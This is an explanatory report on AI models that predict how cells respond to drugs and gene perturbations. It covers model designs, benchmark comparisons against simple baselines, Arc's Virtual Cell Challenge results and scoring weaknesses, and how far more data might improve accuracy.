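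Averages are still useful, and *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* notes that they are easier to predict than varied responses. Ginkgo Datapoints, a division of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, measures whole groups of cells together, which gives a clearer signal. Its method detects nearly 10,000 genes per condition, compared with about 1,500 per cell for single-cell sequencing, according to GEN. Such data may be enough to rank drugs by their overall effect, but they can't train a model to predict which cells will resist them.

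### The main kinds of model

The table lists models that Biohub and Arc have released. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a cell, gene or protein, so that similar ones have similar lists.

| Model | Input | What its developers train it to do | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TranscriptFormer (Biohub) | One cell's RNA counts | Predict the next gene and its count | Embeddings and predicted counts |
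| scLDM (Biohub) | Random numbers and, if wanted, a cell type | Turn noise into a realistic cell profile | RNA counts for an artificial cell |
| GREmLN (Biohub) | RNA counts and a network of genes | Fill in hidden values | Embeddings of genes and cells |
| rBio (Biohub) | A question in ordinary language | Give answers that agree with a biological model or with data | A written answer |
| State (Arc) | A set of untreated cells and a perturbation | Match the distribution of treated cells | A set of predicted treated cells |
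| ESMC (Biohub) | A protein's amino acids | Predict hidden amino acids | Embeddings of proteins |
| ESMFold2 (Biohub) | Sequences of proteins and other molecules | Position the atoms | A three-dimensional structure |

State is the only one of these models built specifically for the task above. The others could serve as a starting point for such a model or handle a related part of the problem.

### Models of observed cells

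TranscriptFormer is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Its layers use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each part of the input should affect the others. TranscriptFormer goes through a cell's active genes and predicts which gene comes next and how many RNA copies of it the cell has, much as a chatbot predicts the next word in a text.

Its developers described each gene with an embedding of the protein it encodes, taken from an earlier ESM model. Human and mouse genes that encode similar proteins therefore start with similar numbers, so one model can learn from both species. The broadest version, TF-Metazoa, was trained on 112 million cells from 12 species.

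Researchers mostly use TranscriptFormer for its embeddings. In one test, they labelled cells from the testes of one mammal and used the embeddings to find the same cell types in another. *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* reports that the test covered seven cell types and eight species, from humans to platypuses. The paper also found that much simpler methods could do as well or better.

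The initiative's atlases could add more tissues, donors and species to the training data for such a model. To predict drug effects, developers would still have to train it further on treated cells or feed its embeddings into a perturbation model.

### Models that generate cells

Biohub introduced scLDM in November 2025 as a model that can generate realistic single-cell data. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026) describes the model's two stages. First, a transformer compresses each cell's RNA counts into a shorter list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the counts from it. Developers then mix those lists with random noise and train another transformer to remove the noise.

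To generate a cell, scLDM starts with pure noise, removes it step by step and converts the result into gene activity. A user can specify a cell type or leave it open, according to *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025).

The model draws the final counts from a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more variation than simple chance would produce. For a gene with an average count of μ,

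variance = μ + μ²/θ

where a smaller θ means more variation between cells. With an average of 4 and a θ of 2, the variance is 4 + 16/2 = 12. Chance alone would give 4. Without the extra term, the artificial cells would look too much alike.

Generative models suit the initiative's task because their output is a population of cells. If developers trained scLDM with drug labels as well as cell types, it could generate treated cells. But realistic cells can still be wrong predictions, since a model could generate plausible liver cells that look nothing like liver cells treated with that drug.

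Many of these models also cover only some genes. The OneK1K benchmark trained scLDM on the 1,000 most variable of 25,834 genes and filled in the rest by drawing random counts around each gene's average for the cell type. The filled-in counts therefore can't show how those genes vary together within a cell.

### Models that use gene networks or answer questions

GREmLN uses existing knowledge about which genes regulate each other, whereas a standard transformer has to learn from the data which of a cell's thousands of genes are related. GREmLN's attention mechanism includes a regulatory network, so that genes close together in the network have more influence on each other. Its training otherwise resembles the usual method of hiding some values and predicting them from the rest.

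If the network is right, the model needs fewer examples to learn the same relationships. But researchers often infer such networks from undisturbed cells, so some of the links may be wrong. The initiative's perturbation screens could help correct them.

rBio is a language model for biologists who want to ask a question without writing software. A typical question is whether switching off one gene in a certain cell line would change the activity of another. Its developers began with a general language model and trained it further by rewarding good answers. Laboratory results are scarce, so they also used predictions from biological models such as TranscriptFormer to judge the answers.

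If the biological model gives a 70 percent probability that gene B will change, rBio might earn a reward of 0.7 for answering "yes" and 0.3 for answering "no". Training on predictions provides far more practice questions than experiments could, but rBio can also learn the biological model's mistakes and justify them fluently. The initiative's screens would help by replacing some of the predicted answers with measured ones.

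### How perturbation models work

An older model called CPA shows a simple way to predict responses. It reduces a cell to a list of numbers and tries to remove any trace of the treatment, leaving what its developers call a basal state. It then adds learned lists for the treatment and the type of cell:

treated state = basal state + drug and dose + cell type

A decoder turns the sum back into gene activity. CPA can combine a drug and a cell type from its training data, even if the data don't include the two together. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* explains that CPA can't predict a new drug's effect from its name alone.

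Arc released State in June 2025. Its central part, the State Transition model, is a transformer that takes a set of untreated cells and a perturbation label as input. Attention between the cells lets each prediction depend on the rest of the set. This could matter if, for example, a drug mainly affects dividing cells, because the set shows how many cells are dividing.

During training, Adduri and colleagues compared the whole predicted set with a set of real treated cells. They used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match. One simple version is

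D = 2 × average|x − y| − average|x − x′| − average|y − y′|

Here x and x′ are predicted values and y and y′ are measured ones. Suppose two treated cells have 10 and 30 molecules of some RNA. If a model predicts 20 for both, its average is right, but D = 20 − 0 − 10 = 10. If it predicts 10 for one cell and 30 for the other, then D = 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. Training with this measure therefore penalises a model that predicts the right average but the wrong variation between cells.

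The other part of State, the State Embedding model, learned from 167 million cells, mostly from observational collections. It converts each cell into an embedding that is less sensitive to differences between laboratories. The Transition model can then predict how the embedding will change, and a decoder converts the result back into gene activity. The State Embedding model is optional and is most useful for cells in which nobody has tested any perturbation.

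### A worked prediction

Adduri and colleagues' most detailed example concerns C32, a human melanoma cell line, and the cancer drug trametinib. A mutation in C32 keeps the growth protein BRAF overactive. Trametinib blocks MEK, the next protein after BRAF in the signaling chain.

The training data included untreated C32 cells, trametinib's effects on other cell lines, and the effects of some other drugs on C32. They did not include C32 cells treated with trametinib at any dose. The prediction takes six steps:

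1. Researchers take the RNA counts of untreated C32 cells, adjust each cell for its total count and convert the results to logarithms, so that a few very active genes don't dominate. They keep the 2,000 genes that vary most.
2. They group the cells into sets from the same batch. Sets of 256 cells worked best on Tahoe-100M.
3. They add a label for trametinib and its dose. (The paper gives the dose as 0.5 micromolar in the text and 0.05 in the captions.)
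4. The transformer processes the 256 cells and the label together.
5. It produces 256 predicted profiles of treated cells.
6. The researchers compare these profiles with the untreated cells, one gene at a time, and test whether each difference is larger than chance would explain.

Some invented numbers show what happens to a single gene. DUSP6 is a gene that the BRAF signals normally keep active. Suppose that an untreated cell has 10 DUSP6 molecules among 5,000 captured, or 20 per 10,000. Its value after the first step is

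ln(1 + 20) = 3.04

If State predicts 1.79 for a treated cell, reversing the logarithm gives e^1.79 − 1, or about 5 per 10,000. Biologists usually report the change on a scale where each unit is a doubling or a halving:

log₂(5/20) = −2

The model therefore predicts that trametinib will cut DUSP6 activity to a quarter. In practice, researchers calculate this from many cells, not one.

A much simpler method would apply the drug's average effect on other cell lines to C32. If DUSP6 had fallen by half on average in those lines, the method would predict the same fall in C32, however much C32 depended on BRAF. State can predict a larger fall when C32's untreated cells resemble those of lines that responded more strongly.

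State's predictions matched the real C32 cells much better than simple averages did. For each of five cell lines held back for testing, State identified more than 30 of the 100 genes that trametinib changed most, while the averages identified fewer than seven. But State's typical predictions are less impressive than this example, which Adduri and colleagues chose after ranking over 700 treatments by how much State improved on the averages. Trametinib was in the top two.

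### What State can't yet do, and what Arc built next

State's published tests covered drugs and genes that were already in its training data from other cells. Adduri and colleagues plan to work on better descriptions of perturbations, which they expect will help State connect drugs with genetic changes and predict the effects of combinations. They also had not tested State on an entirely new dataset without first training it on some of that dataset's cells. The universal model that Kleinstreuer described would need to handle both new perturbations and new datasets.

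In early 2026 Arc released Stack, a model that takes data from cells as a prompt. Given data from immune cells treated with a drug, it can predict how epithelial cells, which line organs, would respond to the same drug. It doesn't need retraining for each new prediction. Its developers trained it on 149 million cells from public sequencing data, then on another 55 million so that it could use one set of cells as a prompt for predicting another.

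Arc used Stack to create Perturb Sapiens from Tabula Sapiens, Biohub's atlas of undisturbed human cells. Perturb Sapiens contains predictions for about 20,000 combinations of cell type, tissue and perturbation. Arc Institute's *Stack* reports that some of the predictions captured real differences between cell types in laboratory tests on epithelial cells, although they were less accurate than experiments. Biohub would need to keep such predictions clearly separate from measurements in any shared collection, or developers could train new models on an earlier model's errors.

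Arc is now developing a second version of State that draws on both models. Other developers are building larger models. Xaira Therapeutics introduced X-Cell, which has up to 4.9 billion parameters, in March 2026. It trained the model on a new dataset of 25.6 million cells from 16 biological contexts.

These designs suggest what the initiative's screens should contain. A model like State needs untreated cells from the same batch as the treated ones, and it benefits from data on the same perturbation in many cell types. A model like Stack can also learn from patient samples that nobody has treated in a laboratory. Data on drugs' chemical structures would help either design predict the effects of drugs that weren't in its training data.

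### Biohub's protein models

Biohub's most advanced models are models of proteins. On May 27, 2026, it released ESMC, a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences from all of life (Biohub, 2026). The largest version has 6 billion parameters in 80 layers, according to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*.

Developers hide some of a protein's amino acids and train ESMC to predict them from the others. For each one, the training penalty is

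−ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. To do well, the model has to learn which amino acids depend on each other. Two that touch in the folded protein often change together during evolution, even if they are far apart in the chain, so sequences contain information about shape.

ESMFold2 uses that information to predict structures. Its developers left ESMC unchanged and trained a second network on top of it. This network uses diffusion, as scLDM does, but turns noise into atom positions instead of RNA counts. It can also predict how a protein fits together with DNA or a small molecule, and it provides confidence scores.

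Many earlier systems need a collection of related proteins for each structure they predict. For ESMFold2 the collection is optional, and the model runs about ten times as fast without it, according to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*. That speed helped Biohub predict 1.1 billion structures for its ESM Atlas.

Biohub has also used ESMFold2 to search for new proteins, each predicted to bind to one of five target proteins important in cancer and immunity. In laboratory tests, 36 to 88 percent of the small designs bound, depending on the target, as did 15 to 29 percent of the designs based on antibodies. Some of the designs for the target PD-L1 restored signalling in T cells.

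This is strong evidence that a model trained on enough biological data can produce useful designs. It is weaker evidence that the same approach will work for cells, because nobody yet has a comparable body of data on how cells respond. Knowing that a protein binds to PD-L1 also doesn't tell us how the body's other cells will react to it.

Biohub's licence for the ESM models allows commercial use, but Arc offers State only for noncommercial use. A drug company therefore can't simply adopt State.

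### Joining proteins, cells and tissues

Biohub does not appear to have published a model that connects proteins, cells and tissues. Its major model release of 2026 covers only proteins and the molecules they bind. In April it promised data at every level from proteins to tissues, and its virtual-cell programme aims to model cells across tissues and people, according to Axios.

Some models already connect different kinds of biological data. VariantFormer, which Biohub released with scLDM, predicts how a person's genetic differences affect gene activity in different tissues. Training such a model requires DNA and RNA data from the same donors, which are harder to share openly than RNA counts alone. TranscriptFormer connects proteins to cells in a limited way by using protein embeddings to represent genes. Those embeddings encode a protein's properties, but not how much of it a cell has or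 where it is.

Connecting proteins and cells more fully would require measuring protein amounts, locations and binding partners, ideally in cells with known perturbations. Location matters because about 60 percent of human genes encode proteins found in more than one part of the cell, often with different functions in each, according to GEN. ProtiCelli, a model trained on 1.23 million images from the Human Protein Atlas, can generate images showing where 12,800 proteins sit inside a cell. Cryo-electron tomography could add the shapes of the larger structures that proteins form.

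Moving from cells to tissues requires data on how cells affect each other. A simple model could update every cell in turn:

next state of cell = f(present state, perturbation, signals from neighbours)

If a drug makes one T cell release a signal, nearby cells respond, and their responses may change the T cell. A screen of separated cells can help train a model to predict the first two steps but contains little information about the third. Spatial transcriptomics can show which cells are neighbours, and videos of living tissue can show the order in which they respond. *Towards World Models in Biomedical Research* (2026) proposes experiments on organoids as a foundation for tissue models, because these experiments can show how connected cells respond over time.

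Linking today's models would not be enough. *PRAXIS-VirtualCell* warns that they often cover different species, genes and conditions, so one model's output may not be a valid input for the next, even if software can pass it along. Errors also build up. If three linked models are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 51 percent of the time (0.8³).

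GenBio's alternative, AIDO Cell, keeps one internal description of the cell, which different interventions can change and from which different measurements can be read. Training such a system would be easier if laboratories applied the same perturbation to the same kind of cell, measured its RNA and proteins, and took images of it. This is a reason for Biohub to coordinate its projects closely.

Researchers disagree about how soon these other measurements are needed. Emma Lundberg, who co-directs the Human Protein Atlas and co-founded GenBio, worries about a "streetlight effect" in which the field collects what is easiest to measure. Hani Goodarzi of Arc agrees that a cell is more than its RNA, but he thinks one type of data can support general models if there is enough of it, as text did for language models. The initiative's plan to collect many types of data is closer to Lundberg's view.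 The plan is also more expensive, so each type will get less of the budget.

### What the partners want to use the models for

NIH hopes the models will help scientists find drug targets, choose which ideas to test and explore biological questions on a computer. In Biohub's April announcement, Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu described the search for a target as finding "which levers to pull" to return a diseased cell to health. This turns the prediction task around. Instead of asking what a given perturbation will do, researchers look for the perturbation a that makes

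distance between predicted F(diseased, a) and measured F(healthy)

as small as possible. With a good model, they could try all 20,000 human genes on a computer and test only the best few in a laboratory. If switching off one gene looked promising, a protein model could then help design a molecule to block its protein.

No one has yet shown this whole sequence working. The published ESMFold2 binders are evidence for the design step, but Biohub chose five targets biologists already knew were important. The best example of choosing perturbations is still Google DeepMind's use of CellGemma to find compounds that made thyroid cancer cells easier for immune cells to kill.

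Biohub has reported two other projects that use AI in drug research. In one, scientists switched off genes in human skin cells and used an AI "novelty filter" to pick surprising targets for psoriasis. According to Biohub, gels based on the results worked as well in mice as a widely used injected drug. Because the targets came from a laboratory screen, the project is better evidence that perturbation data are useful than that a model can replace experiments. In the other project, researchers are using AI to look for drug combinations that attack all of a tumour's cell states at once.

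Choosing experiments is probably the most realistic early use of these models, because a model can save work without always being right. If 1 in 100 compounds has a desired effect but 1 in 10 of a model's top choices does, researchers need a tenth as many tests to find each success. They also discover the model's mistakes before anyone gives a compound to a patient.

Explaining disease is harder. Tom Sercu of Biohub gives the example of a doctor studying a rare autoimmune disease, who might start with a patient's genome and predict how each main type of immune cell behaves in health and disease. This is still a hope, and it would require a model to connect DNA to many cell types and make reliable predictions for a disease with very few patients.

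Even an accurate prediction might not explain the disease. *Virtual cells* notes that a model that matches the final state of treated cells may not have learned the steps that led there. Two different chains of events can produce the same RNA counts after 24 hours. A virtual cell could suggest an experiment to tell them apart, but researchers would still have to run it. They could measure earlier time points, or block one chain and see whether the response changes.

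## Can today's models predict cell responses, and will more data make them accurate?

The best current models predict some cell responses better than a simple average does, but they are far less accurate than repeating the experiment. More data from perturbation experiments would probably help. The initiative's plan depends on how much data it would take to make a model accurate, which nobody knows.

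### Deep learning against simple guesses

How good a model looks depends on what its developers compare it with. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced GEARS, a model that uses known gene functions to predict the effect of changing a gene that was left unchanged in the training data. GEARS beat an older neural network, a method based on gene networks, and a simple prediction that nothing changes. The comparison didn't include another simple prediction, the average of all the responses in the training data.

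*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025) tested GEARS, CPA and five foundation models against guesses of this kind. Three of the foundation models weren't built for the task, so the team added a simple step to turn those models' embeddings into gene activity.

The first test was to predict what happens when researchers activate two genes at once. The data came from K562, a line of leukaemia cells, in which an earlier team had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models learned from all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the other 62. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits of the pairs and measured the error over the 1,000 most active genes:

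error = √Σ(predicted − measured)²

One baseline predicted the effect of a pair of changes by adding the effects of the two single changes, using no data on pairs. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

Adding the effects of single-gene changes can't reveal interactions between genes, so the team also tested whether the models could. The data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. No model found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from an untreated cell. That baseline finds some by accident, such as when two genes each have a strong effect but the pair has a weak one, so predicting no change is closer to the truth than adding the two effects. The models seldom predicted synergy, in which two changes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and those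 predictions were rarely correct.

The second test used single genes that were missing from the training data, in K562 and in RPE1, a line of retinal cells. Here the team added a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the measured activity of every gene after every perturbation, and b is each gene's average across the perturbations. G holds ten numbers for each measured gene, P holds ten for each perturbed gene, and W is a table of 100 numbers that connects the two. If every entry in W is zero, the linear model predicts each gene's average for every perturbation. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either the linear model or the plain average.

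The linear model consistently beat everything else in the test when the team took P from a perturbation screen in the other cell line. Gene descriptions that foundation models had learned from atlases of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This supports the initiative's emphasis on interventional data and suggests that more observational atlases would help much less with this task.

The study covers only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and the team didn't remove perturbations that might have failed to change their target gene. The team did ask the models' developers to check its code, and CPA's developers sent a correction. The corrected version performed worse, so the team reported the original results.

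Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), from the drug company Pfizer, described a simple baseline that outperformed the best deep-learning methods. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* covers a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a treatment already tested on other groups. Its calibration method did at least as well as the deep-learning models on four datasets.

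### Do these tests measure the right thing?

The average is hard to beat partly because, as Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, treated cells in a screen often differ from controls in ways that have little to do with the particular gene targeted. Almost any disturbance may cause stress or change how often the cells divide.

Suppose every perturbation in a screen changes the same 100 genes by 2 units each, and also changes 10 genes specific to it by 1 unit each. The squared changes add up to 100 × 2² = 400 for the shared response and 10 × 1² = 10 for the specific one. A model that predicts only the shared response will account for 400 of the 410, or about 98 percent, without using any information about which gene researchers switched off.

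Common error measures can therefore give a high score to a model that has learned nothing specific to a perturbation, and can make a real improvement in predicting the specific effects look trivial. Some researchers propose weighting the measures, for example by counting a gene more heavily when it responds to the perturbation. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several recent benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better, but concludes that the question is still open.

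This criticism of the metrics doesn't show that the older models work well. *Systema*, the framework that drew attention to these shared responses, also found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT (one of the foundation models above) on ten datasets.

The right measure of a model depends on its use. A drug developer who wants to pick the best of 20,000 genes can't use the average response, which is the same for every gene. A model with a larger overall error could still be valuable if it ranked the genes well, but its developers would have to show that it did.

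### The newest large comparison

Google DeepMind's CellGemma, released on December 1, 2026, is the strongest recent evidence in favour of deep learning. It predicts how far each response departs from the average rather than the whole response, so the part common to all responses can't dominate its training. Wang and colleagues trained it on 564 million cell profiles and compared it with eight other methods in 32 tests on drugs, genes, cell types or donors held back from training.

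Disagreement between repeat experiments limits how well any model can score. CellGemma recovered 49 percent of the achievable signal. The average response recovered 33 percent, and the best published competitor that could handle a broad range of the tests recovered 31 percent. CellGemma thus closed about a quarter of the gap between the average and the limit:

(49 − 33) / (100 − 33) = 24 percent

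Performance varied widely between tests. For drugs in Tahoe-100M that were new to the model, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.56, against 0.26 for the average. For new genes in a screen of human stem cells, it was 0.16, against 0.11. A Korean summary of the release, *CellGemma* (2026), notes that the training data are skewed towards cancer cell lines and immune cells, so nobody has confirmed that the model works for other tissues. In the laboratory test on thyroid cancer, the compounds the model helped select barely increased the killing of tumour cells in one of the three cell lines.

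CellGemma's own developers ran this comparison. A contest in which the organisers keep the answers secret is a better test.

### Arc's first Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute has run such a contest since 2025. For the first contest, it measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after reducing the activity of 300 genes, one at a time. It gave contestants the results for some of the genes and asked them to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams submitted results and more than 300 made a final entry, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*.

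Arc used three scores:

- The perturbation discrimination score measured whether the prediction for one gene was closer to the real result for that gene than to the results for the others.
- The differential expression score measured whether a model had found the genes that became more or less active.
- The mean absolute error measured how far the predicted activity was from the measured activity, averaged over all genes.

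Almost every model did worse than the baseline on the third score. Arc didn't penalise scores below the baseline, so the leading teams ignored that score and focused on the other two. Arc concluded that models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics", though it saw significant progress on the first two.

The winners, from the company BioMap Research, combined a new foundation model with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. They reported that purely AI-based approaches didn't consistently beat statistical baselines on the last two scores. The third-place team used a statistical method that drew on results from other cell lines.

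Much simpler entries also did well. In *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, pablormier recounts how one academic team came 14th with a model that trained in minutes. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a regression method from 1970 led the contest for a while before finishing 15th.

### How exaggeration raised the score

Contestants soon found a weakness in the discrimination score. A simple version of the score is the share of other perturbations whose real results are farther from the prediction than the correct perturbation's result. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences across all genes. The table gives invented results for three perturbations and two measured genes, as changes from untreated cells.

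| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect of A | +2 | −2 |
| Real effect of B | +0.5 | 0 |
| Real effect of C | 0 | −0.5 |
| Prediction for A | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Same prediction, multiplied by 10 | +5 | −5 |

The original prediction has the right directions but is too weak. Its distance is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 from A, but 0.5 from B and 0.5 from C. Both wrong answers are closer than the right one, so it scores 0.

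Multiplying the prediction by 10 puts it 6 away from A and 9.5 away from B and C. This adds no information about the cell, but the right answer, A, is now the closest, so the score rises to 1. The average error per gene doubles from 1.5 to 3, which is worse than the 2 that a contestant would get by predicting no change.

gmdbioinformatics (2025), in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, reported that transformations of this general kind could multiply a team's score, and that random data sometimes scored better than the top models after such treatment. Arc Institute replied that teams still needed real biological signal to do well on the differential expression score. It also added a $100,000 prize for the best average rank over seven measures, which went to Altos Labs, a biotechnology company, for a model that generates populations of treated cells.

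A team's place on the leaderboard therefore depended on how well it understood the scoring as well as the cells. LaPierre wrote in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that the contest "didn't quite work out as most people hoped", though he didn't blame Arc.

One useful property of the discrimination score is that a model giving the same average prediction for every gene scores about 0.5, the same as random guessing, because that prediction is close to some real results and far from others. A contest needs measures like this to detect whether a model has learned anything specific.

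### The 2026 challenge

Arc made the second contest harder and closer to what biologists need. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a contest using six cell lines from different tissues, three for practice and three for the final ranking. For each line, contestants received data on untreated cells and a list of genes that would be turned down. They got no examples of how those cells respond to such changes, but could train on any other data.

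Arc also replaced the scoring. According to the documentation for its software, *cell_eval2*, the contest used six measures, including the size of the error, the direction of each gene's change and the overlap between the predicted and real sets of responding genes. The software puts each measure on a common scale:

score = (model − baseline) / (repeat experiment − baseline)

A model that predicts no better than the average response scores 0, and one that predicts as well as a repeat of the experiment scores 1. If the average has an error of 10, a repeat has an error of 4 and a model has an error of 7, the model scores (10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = 0.5.

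Illumina won in November with 0.4399, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. If the total is a simple average of the six measures, Illumina's predictions scored, on average, 44 percent of the way from what predicting the average response would score to what a repeat experiment would score. The total is not the percentage of predictions that were right.

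| Place | Team | Score | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | 0.4399 | Its own Billion Cell Atlas, with more than 200 cell lines |
| 2 | FlowState (two independent researchers) | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets covering 86 kinds of cell or condition |
| 3 | Xaira Therapeutics | 0.3263 | More than 37 million cells from its own and other screens |

The leading teams all started from the results of real experiments in which researchers had turned down the same gene in other cells, then adjusted those results for the new cell line. They could do this because public screens of two other cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 genes. Even Xaira, which has a large foundation model, combined the model's output with earlier results and applied a statistical correction. FlowState used no pretrained foundation model.

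According to DeepTech深科技, Arc's analysis of the results found that the models were good at predicting responses that cell lines share but poor at predicting those that differ between lines. In the practice round, the ten best models' predictions for the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the real data. Measurement noise may explain part of that gap, because it makes responses look less alike than they are, but the gap is probably too large for noise to explain all of it.

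David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models don't yet add much information beyond a real measurement from another cell line. This is a serious limitation because a virtual cell is supposed to be most useful where no good measurement exists.

The models also predicted too many changes. In the practice round, reducing a gene's activity typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Even if 44 genes changed and the 500 included all of them, the overlap would be only 44/500, or 9 percent. Illumina evidently won on other measures. In the final round, the models did noticeably worse on U-87MG, a brain tumour line in which a typical perturbation changed 102 genes, than on the other two lines, where it changed 25 and 32.

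The contest left out most of what the initiative's partners want to predict. It had no drugs, no combinations and no cells taken directly from patients. Arc also chose perturbations with strong effects, which are easier to tell apart from noise. The task changed so much between the two years that the scores can't be used to measure how fast the field is improving. Arc could fix this by keeping one set of results secret and testing new models on it every year.

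### How much would more data help?

Alex Rives told Axios in April that most current datasets cover about a billion cells and that Biohub hoped to get "an order of magnitude or more beyond that". In October, according to KSL, he said current data covered hundreds of millions of cells and would eventually cover trillions. He may have counted different collections in the two interviews, but the goal grew from roughly ten times today's data to a thousand times or more.

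Rives also acknowledged in April that nobody yet knows "the slope of the scaling law" for cells. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to the amount of data, the number of parameters or the computing power. For data, the usual form is

error = E + A/N^α

N is the amount of data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind, for example because the measurements are noisy or leave out proteins. A sets the size of the error that more data can reduce, and α is the slope Rives referred to. The table shows how much of the reducible error disappears as N grows.

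| α | 10 times the data | 100 times | 1,000 times | Data needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 37% | 50% | About 1,000 times |
| 0.2 | 37% | 60% | 75% | 32 times |
| 0.3 | 50% | 75% | 87% | 10 times |

If α is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the reducible error. If α is 0.1, it removes only 21 percent of the error (10^−0.1 = 0.79), and halving the error takes a thousand times as much data.

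At the rough minimum price of 5 cents per cell, 10 billion cells would cost $500 million, which the partners could afford. A trillion cells would cost $50 billion, nearly 40 times the $1.3 billion they have committed since April. The initiative could make models much more accurate at today's prices if the slope is 0.3, but it would need much cheaper measurements or better models if the slope is 0.1.

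Under a scaling law of the usual form with α = 0.3, each tenfold increase in data reduces error by half as much as the one before. A reducible error of 0.40 falls to 0.20 with ten times the data, to 0.10 with a hundred times and to 0.05 with a thousand times. Axios paraphrased Rives as saying that the usefulness of a model's predictions "increases exponentially" with the scale of the data, but a scaling law of this form implies nearly the opposite for error.

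A model's usefulness can still rise faster than its accuracy. If a model ranks drug targets slightly too poorly to be worth using, a small improvement might make it worth using. But that would be a jump at a threshold, not exponential growth, and nobody knows where the threshold is. "Exponentially" was the reporter's word, and Rives's own remark that the slope is unknown is a better guide to what he can promise.

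Biohub could estimate the slope early by training the same model on larger and larger parts of its first dataset. Even then, a long-range forecast would be fragile, because a small difference in one measurement could change whether more cells seem worth buying. Suppose the error is 0.60 with 10 million cells and 0.50 with 100 million. If it is 0.42 with a billion, the curve has an α of about 0.1 and an E of 0.10, and the predicted error at a trillion cells is 0.26. If it is 0.45 with a billion, α is 0.3 and E is 0.40, and the predicted error at a trillion is 0.41.

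The second case also shows that a steep slope isn't enough. When E is large, it is better to improve the measurements than to collect more of the same kind.

### More cells, or more kinds of cell?

N is a single number in the formula, but laboratories can increase it either by measuring the same perturbations in more cells or by adding new genes, drugs, tissues and donors.

The evidence so far favours varied training data, though none of it comes from a controlled test. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues predicted cell responses better with data from one perturbation screen in another cell line than with foundation models trained on millions of undisturbed cells. In the 2026 challenge, FlowState used public data from 86 kinds of cell or condition and narrowly beat Xaira. AgingLab, a Korean company, used public data from only 32 kinds and came sixth among 805 teams.

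Illumina's win is the best argument for Biohub's plan. The company had more perturbation data than its rivals, collected in a consistent way from over 200 cell lines, and it finished 0.105 ahead of second place, while second and seventh place were only 0.02 apart. Illumina (2026) credited its Billion Cell Atlas in the headline of its announcement. But Illumina also used careful statistics to decide which earlier experiments to trust, so the data may not explain the whole lead. Illumina could settle this by rerunning its method on public data alone.

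CellGemma's results don't settle the question either, because its lead over older models could come from its training data of hundreds of millions of cells, its new way of representing genes or its new training target. Wang and colleagues themselves note that developers disagree about whether data scale and variety, built-in biological knowledge or model size matters most. *The Landscape of Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a review by Ding (2026), lists scaling and perturbation prediction among the problems that remain difficult.

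A fair test would keep the number of cells fixed and change only their variety. Biohub could train one model on 100 million cells from 10 cell types and another on 100 million cells from 100 types, then test both on cell types absent from both training sets. Biohub could use the result to decide whether to spend the next $100 million on deeper screens or broader ones.

More variety may help most with the weakness Arc found. A model trained on the effects of turning down a gene in only two cell lines has little data from which to learn why a third responds differently. With 200 lines, it could learn which features of untreated cells go along with a stronger or weaker response. But Illumina's own model still predicted responses that were too alike, so even 200 lines may be too few, or the RNA of untreated cells may not contain the necessary information. In that case, the initiative's measurements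 of proteins and tissue would matter more than another billion RNA profiles.

### What protein prediction had that cells lack

Biohub and Arc both hope to repeat the success of AlphaFold, which in 2020 predicted the structures of many proteins with an accuracy close to that of experiments. Protein scientists had worked towards this for decades. They started the Protein Data Bank in 1971, and from 1994 they held a contest called CASP every two years, in which teams predicted structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published.

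CASP worked well because most of its proteins had one main structure, which laboratories could measure precisely enough for everyone to agree on how close a prediction was. A cell's response has no comparable single right answer, and the organisers of the Virtual Cell Challenge had to replace their scoring after one year.

AlphaFold's developers could also use millions of protein sequences that evolution had already produced, whereas cell biologists have to pay for experiments to get nearly every example of a perturbation.

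The comparison is encouraging in some ways. AlphaFold's developers trained it on fewer than 200,000 known structures, so a good method can achieve a lot with a modest number of precise examples. Cell biologists can also produce data much faster than protein scientists could, because one pooled screen tests thousands of genes at once. Arc Institute argues that AlphaFold was important because biologists found it accurate enough to use, more than because of its results on any benchmark.

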